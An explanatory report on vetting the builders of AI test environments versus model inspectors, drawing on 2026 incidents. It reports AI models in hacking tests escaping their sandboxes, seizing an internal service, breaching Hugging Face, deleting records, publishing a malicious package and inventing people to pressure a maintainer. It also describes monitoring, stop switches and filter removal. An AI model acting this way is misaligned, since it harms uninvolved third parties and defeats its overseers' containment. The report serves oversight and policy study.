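# Who Should Be Trusted to Contain AI Models, and Who to Inspect Them

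## The two roles and who fills them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test each new model before they release it. Some of these tests are deliberately hazardous. Testers give the model a computer network to see whether it can break in, and ask it for help making a biological weapon to see whether it complies. Such tests need a closed environment for the model to run in and competent people to examine it there. A developer can use its own staff for both, but it often turns to outsiders because it lacks the specialists or because the public has little reason to take a company's word about its own product. It then has to decide who may build the environment and who may examine the model inside it.

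A containment environment is a set of isolated computers and networks in which a model runs so that its actions cannot reach the outside world. Whoever designs, builds or operates one holds the containment role, while the inspection role belongs to anyone who gets access to a model, its records or its developer's staff to judge the model's abilities or safety. The difference began to matter in practice in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic alone has counted four such cases.

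### What containment consists of

The containment role consists of four jobs, which different people can hold. Design means deciding which machines, accounts and network paths the model should be able to reach, and what the testers tell the model about them. Operation means configuring the real machines to match the design, checking that they do, and starting the runs. Monitoring means reading the network traffic and the model's transcripts (the running log of its reasoning and commands), ideally during the test. The fourth job is stopping a run, which requires the authority to decide and a working switch.

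OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the separate system the company built as its switch. This central software tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time people or monitoring software take to notice trouble.

A contractor can fill part of the containment role without having a copy of the model. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may stay on the developer's servers while the model's commands run on machines the contractor set up. If containment fails in that arrangement, the model's actions reach systems outside the contractor's machines, but the weights remain on the developer's servers.

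### What inspection consists of

Inspectors differ mainly in how much access they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into black-box (send queries, read the answers), grey-box (see some internal signals, or retrain the model on chosen data) and white-box (see all the internals). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a further class, "outside-the-box", for training details, source code, logs and company documents.

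Both schemes order access by what an evaluator can learn. This makes them less useful for deciding whom to trust, which depends more on what the holder could do with the access. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a model without its safety training as black-box access, along with ordinary queries, while *Frontier AI Auditing* groups it with company documents. Four levels suit that decision better: ordinary queries, queries with safeguards switched off, internal records and staff interviews, and the weights.

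An inspector using ordinary queries sends the model tasks through an API (the interface other software uses to access a model) and reads the responses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 largely this way before its release. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and received a little more information from Anthropic. The tasks were not enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

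A dishonest holder of this access can do roughly what any paying customer could, only earlier. It might leak what the model can do or when it will come out, or bet on that information. METR (2026) warns its staff about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. The holder might also ask the model many innocent-looking questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation (Ynetnews, *Meet the gatekeepers of AI*). Carelessness seems more likely than any of this. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models from a badly secured application that a METR researcher had put online. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used credits that METR (2026) valued at about $600,000.

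Developers put filters around a released model to block dangerous answers, and they train the model itself to refuse. Testers who want to know the worst a model could do ask for the filters to be turned off, and sometimes for a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filter disabled for one week in April 2026. A dishonest tester could use such access to get capable help with the acts the safeguards are meant to prevent. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. A careless tester could leak methods of getting past the filters, which others could then use on the public version.

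Unguarded access can also spread much further than anyone intends. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, some 50,000 people on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback had unfiltered access between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with screening that Anthropic later judged inadequate, and the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging. Anthropic reviewed the raw transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the case is better evidence of how loosely a company can control this access than of harm. However, a few contractors on the same platforms exploited a flaw to get a key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models.

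Inspectors use internal records and staff interviews to examine the company rather than the model. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

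Some evaluators now work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this because testing only the finished model is too late to catch damage done during development, and because much of the risk lies in the company's own monitoring and procedures. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief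 executive, had pledged.

At this level the danger is mostly to trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models, when it will release them, and where its defences are weak. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A dishonest inspector could also slant its findings, and few readers could catch it because so few people see the evidence. Developers' precautions make slanted findings even harder to catch. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

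METR's security rules treat a developer's business and technical secrets as more sensitive than access to unguarded models. This ranking makes sense for a nonprofit that depends on developers for access, but someone mainly worried about biological weapons might well reverse it.

Weights differ from other kinds of access because nobody can take them back once they have been copied. Whoever has a copy can run the model with no filter, log or stop switch, or retrain it until it refuses nothing. A careless holder who lets a thief copy the weights does the same damage. Charnock and colleagues note that developers can let inspectors study a model's internals through an API or on site, so that the weights never leave the company's servers. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because detailed internal signals help a skilled person reverse-engineer a model. They cite research suggesting that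 an evaluator could use such signals to recover some of the model's parameters, or conceivably the weights.

### Who does what today

Developers largely decide who else gets in. Testing by outsiders before release rests on voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on the companies' good side. The main holders of the two roles in late 2026 are these:

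| Who | Containment role | Inspection role |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Design, run, monitor and stop their own environments | Examine their own models at every level |
| Evaluation contractors: Irregular, EquiStamp, Accenture | Irregular supplies environments for hacking tests | Irregular and EquiStamp build tests; Accenture is to evaluate models from inside Anthropic |
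| Government institutes: UK AISI, CAISI | UK AISI runs hacking tests of its own; CAISI can test in classified settings | Tests before release, often with safeguards reduced or off |
| METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Transluce, Goodfire | METR runs tests on its own platform | From API queries up to records and staff interviews |
| Early-access customers | None, beyond securing their own systems | Ordinary queries, in the course of using the model |

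Developers remain the largest builders of containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, makes closed environments the company's first line of defence during research. Evaluation contractors are private firms that developers or governments pay to supply tests, test environments or both. The best known is Irregular, which Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023 and run from Tel Aviv. Ynetnews reported that it earns most of its revenue from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has also worked for the UK and the European Union. The consulting company Accenture is a newcomer. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they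 should report.

The government institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, so an agreement with one institute can give several parts of government access to such a model.

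Early-access customers are easy to overlook because they come to use a model and may not have to report on it to anyone. In the United States, some have formal status as trusted partners. Under Executive Order 14409, the government designates certain models as covered frontier models because of their advanced cyber abilities, and trusted partners are the few organizations that receive these models before general release.

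### How one contract comes to cover both roles

Testing a model's hacking ability requires a network for it to attack. The test is usually a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides a piece of secret information on one machine and tells the model to break in and fetch it. Whoever writes the exercise has to build the machines, and often runs them as well, so a developer that buys a test also gets somebody else's containment environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company uses outside partners because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone and because they provide independent assessments of its models. Providing environments is a containment service and assessing models is inspection, but the same supplier may do both.

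The merger can leave a gap between the two parties. In the cases that Anthropic traced to Irregular's environment, Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the companies, and neither had noticed the open connection.

Chris Canal, the chief executive of EquiStamp, told Axios that the firm had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one built on serious software flaws that nobody had yet published. Canal objected that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. One AI company dismissed this concern, saying its model could search the open internet for new ones. The discussion had begun with what to put in a test, but connecting the model to the outside world is a containment decision, and it is far from clear that anyone in the conversation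 had the job of making it.

Inspectors also take on containment without planning to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 live internet access in one of its own hacking tests. That made UK AISI responsible for the test environment as well as the findings. In 2026, METR had to search its own past evaluations for signs that a model had attacked outsiders, because it runs tests as well as judging the results. An initial scan found none.

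Governments already have three ways of vetting outsiders for sensitive work, which cover loyalty and legal reach but not whether an engineer can seal a network. A security clearance, which is a government's decision that a person may see classified information, is meant to establish whether that person can keep a secret. A check for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI, as US defense agencies call it) is meant to establish whether someone abroad could steer the company or get at its sensitive work. A review of jurisdiction covers which country's courts and officials can compel the firm to act, and whose export controls govern who may see the technology. Irregular raises all three issues because it is based in Tel Aviv, its lead investors are from the United States, and it has clients on both sides of the Atlantic.

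## What went wrong in 2026, and who was responsible

Four cases from 2026 show how containment and inspection can fail. In three of them, AI models acted against outside systems during hacking tests. OpenAI ran one set of tests in its own environment, Irregular had built the environments for another set, and UK AISI ran the rest. In the fourth case, which concerns inspection, a group of outsiders used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through the systems of one of the company's vendors. Anthropic had kept the model from general release because of its hacking ability.

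### OpenAI's own environment and Hugging Face

OpenAI built, operated and monitored the environment in this case, so no contractor was responsible for any part of containment. In July 2026 the company was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few of its staff used. It had switched off their cyber filters. The test machines could fetch software through an internal service but were not supposed to have open internet access. On July 8 the models began to get past that restriction. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, after inferring that it might hold answers to the test.

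According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) added that they had used four accounts on four other services. The models also got into OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

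Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose AI was behind it. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The staff switched to an openly available model on their own machines.

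OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own network. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials on July 20 and reported them to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably involved, and went public on July 21. OpenAI had taken 12 days, from July 8 to July 20, to find out where its models had been, and had learned part of the answer from Hugging Face.

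OpenAI had earlier chances to find out. Around May 26, an internal team saw models getting internet access that they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that models had taken administrator control of the internal service. The responders took that copy of the service offline, blocked the routes they had found, and let hacking tests resume on July 7, a day before the models reached the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of what the models had been doing. The company accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

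The monitoring worked better than the decisions that followed it. The staff on call in June deserve some sympathy, because hacking is expected in a hacking test and the intrusion at Hugging Face was still two weeks away. But the responders had already seen the models using the internal service to move around the network, and they apparently had no rule that this alone should end a run. Even after OpenAI knew about the intrusion, stopping took days. The company had shut down the runs of the research model and related models by July 23, stopped training the research model on July 25, and then found one more version to shut down on July 29.

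The internal service ran on another company's software, which had flaws its maker did not know about. But OpenAI chose to host the software and rely on it as a barrier, so OpenAI alone is responsible for the containment failure.

### Irregular's environments and four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, after the first suspicious transcripts turned up. By the next day it had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organizations. All three happened in environments that Irregular built. Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the organizations on July 27, then published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed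 the intrusions.

In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. The first search had relied on an AI agent and had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then ran a much wider search of 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. It found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

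In one incident, a real company shared its name with a fictional target in Irregular's exercise. Anthropic first reported that Claude had extracted credentials there and reached several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that Claude had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, Claude put a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company whose infrastructure Claude then entered.

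Irregular therefore learned of the problem from a client and told other clients about it. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that Irregular had told it on July 29 about a similar case, in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website that it mistook for the fictional target. This case was separate from the Hugging Face breach, although The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) attributed both to Irregular.

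Meta followed on August 5, disclosing that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside organization. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The News. But in a letter to Meta, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's own containment, its detection of anomalies and its process for authorizing tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, had announced that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

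Google also had an incident, which it confirmed only on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model Gemini got into three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular was running. It guessed passwords in one case and found publicly exposed credentials in the other two. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), the model stopped once it identified the companies as real, and it reportedly retrieved no information. Google's security team contacted the companies.

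Irregular told Axios that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so Google seems to have kept quiet for about seven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) relays Google's explanation that this was a case of "mistaken identity" and that the model had acted appropriately. That may be a fair description of the model, but anyone else deciding whether to use Irregular needed to know about the environment, however well Gemini had behaved.

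#### The "misunderstanding"

Anthropic has described the cause as both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" of the machines, which imply different kinds of fault. A misconfiguration would mean that both companies wanted a sealed environment and whoever set up the machines made a mistake, whereas a misunderstanding would mean that the companies wanted different things and one of them may have intended the settings as they were.

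There is some evidence for each. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected tests that typically have internet access to run. Irregular, however, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was not supposed to be able to get online, and its postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, also describes the access as unintentional. But Irregular also argues there that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and it promises a clearer process for documenting each test's setup. Most likely, the two sides had no clear shared record of whether the connection should be open for each test, so nobody could have checked the machines against one.

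Both Anthropic and Irregular could have caught the problem. Anthropic concedes that either company could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped. Anthropic's instructions to Claude also set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden information.

Irregular's defence is mostly that the attacks were hard to spot in the logs. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were full of attacks that the tests were designed to provoke. Clients also typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours. These facts help explain why nobody spotted the attacks. They don't explain the open connection, which Irregular could have found before a run by testing whether a machine could reach an outside address. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute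 for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told The Next Web that isolating a test from the internet is a matter of "basic control measures".

#### What Irregular told the public

By August 7, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all named Irregular. When a reporter asked the firm that day whether any other clients had run into the same flaw, a spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Irregular did notify every affected developer in late July, it already knew about Google when it gave that answer.

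Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and a contractor that reveals its clients' secrets when the press asks would be a poor choice for either role. Its postmortem is harder to excuse. When Irregular published it later in August, the firm stated that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had made none. A reader would have concluded that the three companies already in the news were the only relevant customers.

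Irregular's postmortem gives no total number of incidents. It traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents with the same root cause are still several incidents, and that outside readers had no way to test any of the post's claims. The victims can't be counted by adding up the developers' own reports, because models from several developers attacked the same real website. Irregular says the affected parties have been notified, but neither it nor its clients have said publicly whether they told any regulator.

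Irregular, which has about 50 employees, does not seem to have lost business over this. Its co-founder, Omer Nevo, said in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) that the firm had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger, though he was speaking before the news about Google. Clients may have stayed because they expected the firm to be careful after a serious failure, or because they had few alternatives.

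### UK AISI's deliberate internet access

UK AISI left the connection open so that the models could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. The run began on July 25, four days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked an outside company to pass a test.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Most were part of one sustained effort by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped more by human vigilance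 than by any technical barrier.

On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's general security monitoring picked up the model's use of an anonymity network and flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Evaluators started reviewing the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was faster than OpenAI's response, which took days, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, well before the alert. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, so a less conspicuous model might have gone on for longer.

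UK AISI told GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, about the incident before publishing its report. They worked together to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. UK AISI contacted OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two of the 19 actions, on August 3, six days after the alert. The report was public by August 4.

UK AISI admits that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes in its summary of the technical report that the institute had not told the models what they were forbidden to do on the internet. The instructions did list the networks that the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. In a number of runs, however, an error in the instructions led the model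 to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests that it could have limited this one but hadn't seen the need.

Design was the only one of the four containment jobs that failed here. The machines worked as UK AISI had configured them, and the models did not try to break into its other systems. Stopping worked well. UK AISI also published far more than Irregular did, including the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection. Such openness is easier for a government body because it has no clients to protect. The details are useful to anyone judging what happened, but they are not evidence that the institute is better at building a closed environment.

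#### How much was the model's fault?

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's tests, though it accounted for only 43 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 35 runs. Mythos 5 also published the harmful package from Irregular's environment. So the developer that trained the model may bear some of the responsibility, whoever built the environment.

Anthropic has moved towards that view. In July it called its incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. It withdrew that explanation after a longer analysis, concluding instead that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. In a simulated exercise with similar flaws, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30%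 for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about the real world from such simulations.

A better-behaved model would probably have done less damage in the same environments. But whoever is responsible for containment can't assume the model will behave well, because developers test models before release to find out how they behave. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

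### Mythos Preview and a vendor's environment

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, for a limited group of partner organizations to use in defensive security work. The same day, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it. They were still using it when Bloomberg broke the story on April 21, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account Bloomberg had received. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It has not said publicly whether it had noticed anything before reporters contacted it.

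One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The group got into the model by combining that person's access with a guess about where the model was located. It based the guess on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies training services to AI companies.

Nobody has reported any harm. Bloomberg's unnamed source said the group did not use the model for cyberattacks, but that claim did not come from an audit. Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC (2026), relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access.

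It is uncertain how well this case fits the inspection role. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports, citing the *Financial Review*, that the vendor's identity was unclear, and the vendor's work for Anthropic may not have been testing. The case belongs with inspection because the model stayed where it was supposed to be but the wrong people gained access to it. As far as anyone has reported, the group could send queries but did not obtain the weights. Query access is ordinarily the least dangerous kind, but Anthropic had restricted this model because of what it could do in response to queries.

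The contractor's employee, the vendor and Anthropic share responsibility. The Next Web reported that the employee appears to have helped the group at least in part, which would be a breach of trust. The vendor ran an environment that let it happen. Anthropic had put a restricted model at a location outsiders could guess, and its public statements give no sign that it had noticed two weeks of unauthorized use.

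### The four cases compared

| Case | Who ran the environment | Country | Main cause | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI, a developer | United States | Flaws in a service that served as a barrier; staff let a suspicious run continue | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI made the connection after 12 days |
| Irregular's hacking tests | Irregular, an evaluation contractor | Israel, with an office in the United States | An open internet connection that neither client nor contractor had checked | Anthropic, after up to seven months |
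| UK AISI's hacking tests | UK AISI, a government institute | United Kingdom | Deliberate internet access with too few limits and no live monitoring of the test | UK AISI, within three days |
| Mythos Preview | An unnamed vendor to Anthropic | Unknown | A contractor's worker appears to have helped outsiders gain access | Bloomberg, after two weeks |

Models reached outsiders from three environments, which belonged to OpenAI, an American company; Irregular, a Tel Aviv contractor with American lead investors; and UK AISI, a British government body. OpenAI staff decided not to stop a run, Irregular and its clients did not check a connection, and UK AISI did not reconsider a permission. No public account of these incidents suggests that an owner, a foreign government or a disloyal employee played any part. People could have made the same mistakes under any owner and with any security clearance.

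The argument for vetting is stronger in the Mythos Preview case, where a person with legitimate access appears to have let others in. But a background check might not have helped, since an interest in unreleased AI models would hardly disqualify someone. Tighter limits on what each contractor's account could access might have helped more.

Four cases are too few to conclude much more. Among those where the country is known, each type of organization appears only once, and each is from a different country. Irregular is foreign to its American clients, but it is also much smaller than they are, only three years old, and used to delivering results in two or three days. Any of these might have contributed to its failure, and we can't tell from the table which did. We also can't calculate failure rates, because nobody has published how many test environments each type of organization ran without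 trouble. A contractor that tests models for four developers has more opportunities to fail than one with a single client.

The list of known incidents also depends on who looked for them. Anthropic searched its records only because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and its first search missed an incident. More cases have appeared since. According to the AI Incident Database, in October 2026 agents in tests run by another firm, Trajectory Labs, probed the live website of the research organization Epoch AI and impersonated its employees.

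The cases are weakest as evidence about espionage, which is a large part of what ownership checks are meant to prevent. The hacking tests became known because models left traces on other people's systems or in logs that somebody eventually read, and the forum group showed a reporter that it had access. An owner or employee who copied a developer's secrets would try to leave no trace, so the lack of a known case in 2026 is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

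## How the risks of the two roles differ

A builder can let a model out by getting one setting wrong, without meaning any harm and without ever learning a secret. An inspector can fail in several ways. It may leak what it has learned about the developer, misuse a model that has no safeguards, or give a false assurance, which is a report that a model is safe or weak when it isn't. The two roles differ on six points:

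| Point | Containment role | Inspection role |
|---|---|---|
| What the party can reach | The model's routes to the outside world | The model's answers, the developer's records, at most the weights |
| Whether harm needs bad intent | No; one wrong setting is enough | Misuse does; a leak or a false assurance doesn't |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly strangers whose systems the model reaches | The developer, for leaks; the public, for misuse and false assurances |
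| How soon it shows | Damage within hours, discovery after days or months | Often never for a leak; after release, if at all, for a false assurance |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Partly | Not a leak; a false assurance, sometimes |
| Whether it spreads across clients | Yes, through a shared environment | Yes, through people who know several developers' secrets, or through one poor test used on everyone |

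### Reach and intent

A builder controls the model's routes to the outside, so a builder's mistake can do as much damage as the model can. In the tests that went wrong in Irregular's environments, Claude had its usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts around released models. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Without them, the main remaining barrier should have been network isolation, which was missing. In one run, Claude couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned roughly 9,000 real ones instead.

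An inspector can access only what the developer allows, which sometimes includes the weights. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal to run tests inside sealed hardware, many evaluators get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes work, such as studying a model's internal signals. Developers have apparently never given an evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model just so the evaluator could keep its test questions private.

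Honest mistakes matter more in a hacking test than in an ordinary office. A badly configured office network may cause no trouble for years if nobody attacks it, but in a hacking test an AI agent is already on the network with instructions to look for openings. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, advises developers to expect AI agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take, so an incident can occur without anyone intending harm. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes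 the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

An inspector misuses a model only if it means harm, but it can leak a secret or give a false assurance without meaning any. For example, it may give a false assurance because its tests were too easy. The developer can also cause a false assurance. When an evaluator sends private test questions to a model on the developer's servers, the questions may end up in the training data for a later model, which then passes because it has seen them before. *Double Blind Evals* notes that the usual protections are a contract and a promise not to log the questions, and that both require the evaluator to trust the developer.

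### Who gets hurt, and whether anyone can repair it

Most of the harm from a containment failure falls on strangers. Anthropic runs its hacking tests on machines that have no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data. This sensible precaution meant that when isolation failed, Claude could reach other people's data but not Anthropic's. The security company whose scanner ran Claude's harmful package wasn't a target, and Claude had no information that it existed. Such victims have no contract with the builder and no chance to ask for precautions. The Next Web points out that Irregular had no obligation to disclose anything to the organizations it damaged.

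A leak by an inspector hurts the developer first, but the developer chose the inspector and could set the terms of the work. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules of engagement among the legal safeguards. The public bears more of the harm if an inspector misuses a model or wrongly calls it safe.

Because of these differences, a developer has strong reason to check that an inspector can keep a secret, less reason to check that a builder has protected third parties, and even less to question a favourable report on its own model. Bad publicity partly corrects these incentives, as it did in 2026, but only after somebody has noticed a failure.

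Containment failures do their damage quickly. Other people's machines had already run Claude's harmful package by the time the registry's security systems removed it. Discovering a failure takes longer. An escaped model leaves traces on other people's systems, but a copied secret is still in its place, so nothing looks wrong. An inspector's false assurance is discovered only if someone later gets the model to do what the inspector thought it couldn't.

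The damage from these failures can be only partly repaired at best. If somebody tells the victim of a containment failure what happened, it can replace stolen passwords and restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't recall data that a model has copied. A developer can't recall a leaked training method or set of weights either. False assurances are easier to correct if the developer still hosts the model, because once someone finds the error it can add filters or withdraw the model, which it can't do after publishing the weights.

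Both kinds of failure can spread from one client to another. A spokesperson for Irregular told Martin that the incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". With inspectors, the risk comes mostly from what people remember when they move from one developer's model to the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes two precautions against this, clean rooms, which are isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and clean teams, whose members see confidential information but take no part in their own organization's competitive decisions. These precautions reduce leaks but don't prevent an inspector from running the same inadequate test on every client's model.

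### Protecting secrets and protecting soundness

In the 1970s, computer scientists working for the US military distinguished between failures of secrecy and failures of integrity. Their distinction helps explain why one kind of vetting doesn't suit both roles. Secrecy fails when the wrong person reads something, and integrity fails when someone wrongly changes something that others depend on. Integrity here means that a system still behaves as its designers intended, not that anyone is honest.

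*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) deals with secrecy, and defines a compromise as access to information by someone without the right clearance or without a need to know it. In the Bell-LaPadula model, every user, program and file has a security level. Users may read only files at or below their own level, and write only to files at or above it. Without the rule on writing, a program with access to secret files could copy their contents into a public one. Together, the two rules prevent information from moving to a lower level, even if some of the programs handling it are untrustworthy.

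Kenneth Biba, who like Bell and LaPadula worked at the research organization MITRE, saw that this left half the problem unsolved. His report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many people need to read it for unimportant purposes, but military planners would rely on it in a national emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. No single security level can make a file readable by everyone and alterable by hardly anyone. Biba therefore gave each user and file a separate integrity level, and reversed the rules:

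| | Secrecy (Bell–LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| A user may read | Files at or below the user's level | Files at or above the user's level |
| A user may write to | Files at or above the user's level | Files at or below the user's level |
| The rules prevent | Secrets moving down to people without clearance | Bad data moving up to people who rely on good data |

This version is Biba's "strict" policy, the best known of several in the report. It prevents information from reaching a file with a higher integrity level than the one it came from. If a user reads one file and then writes to another, the reading rule means that the first file's level is at least as high as the user's, and the writing rule means that the second file's level is no higher than the user's. The second file therefore can't have a higher level than the first. The same is true of every later step, so the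 policy works however many users and files the information passes through.

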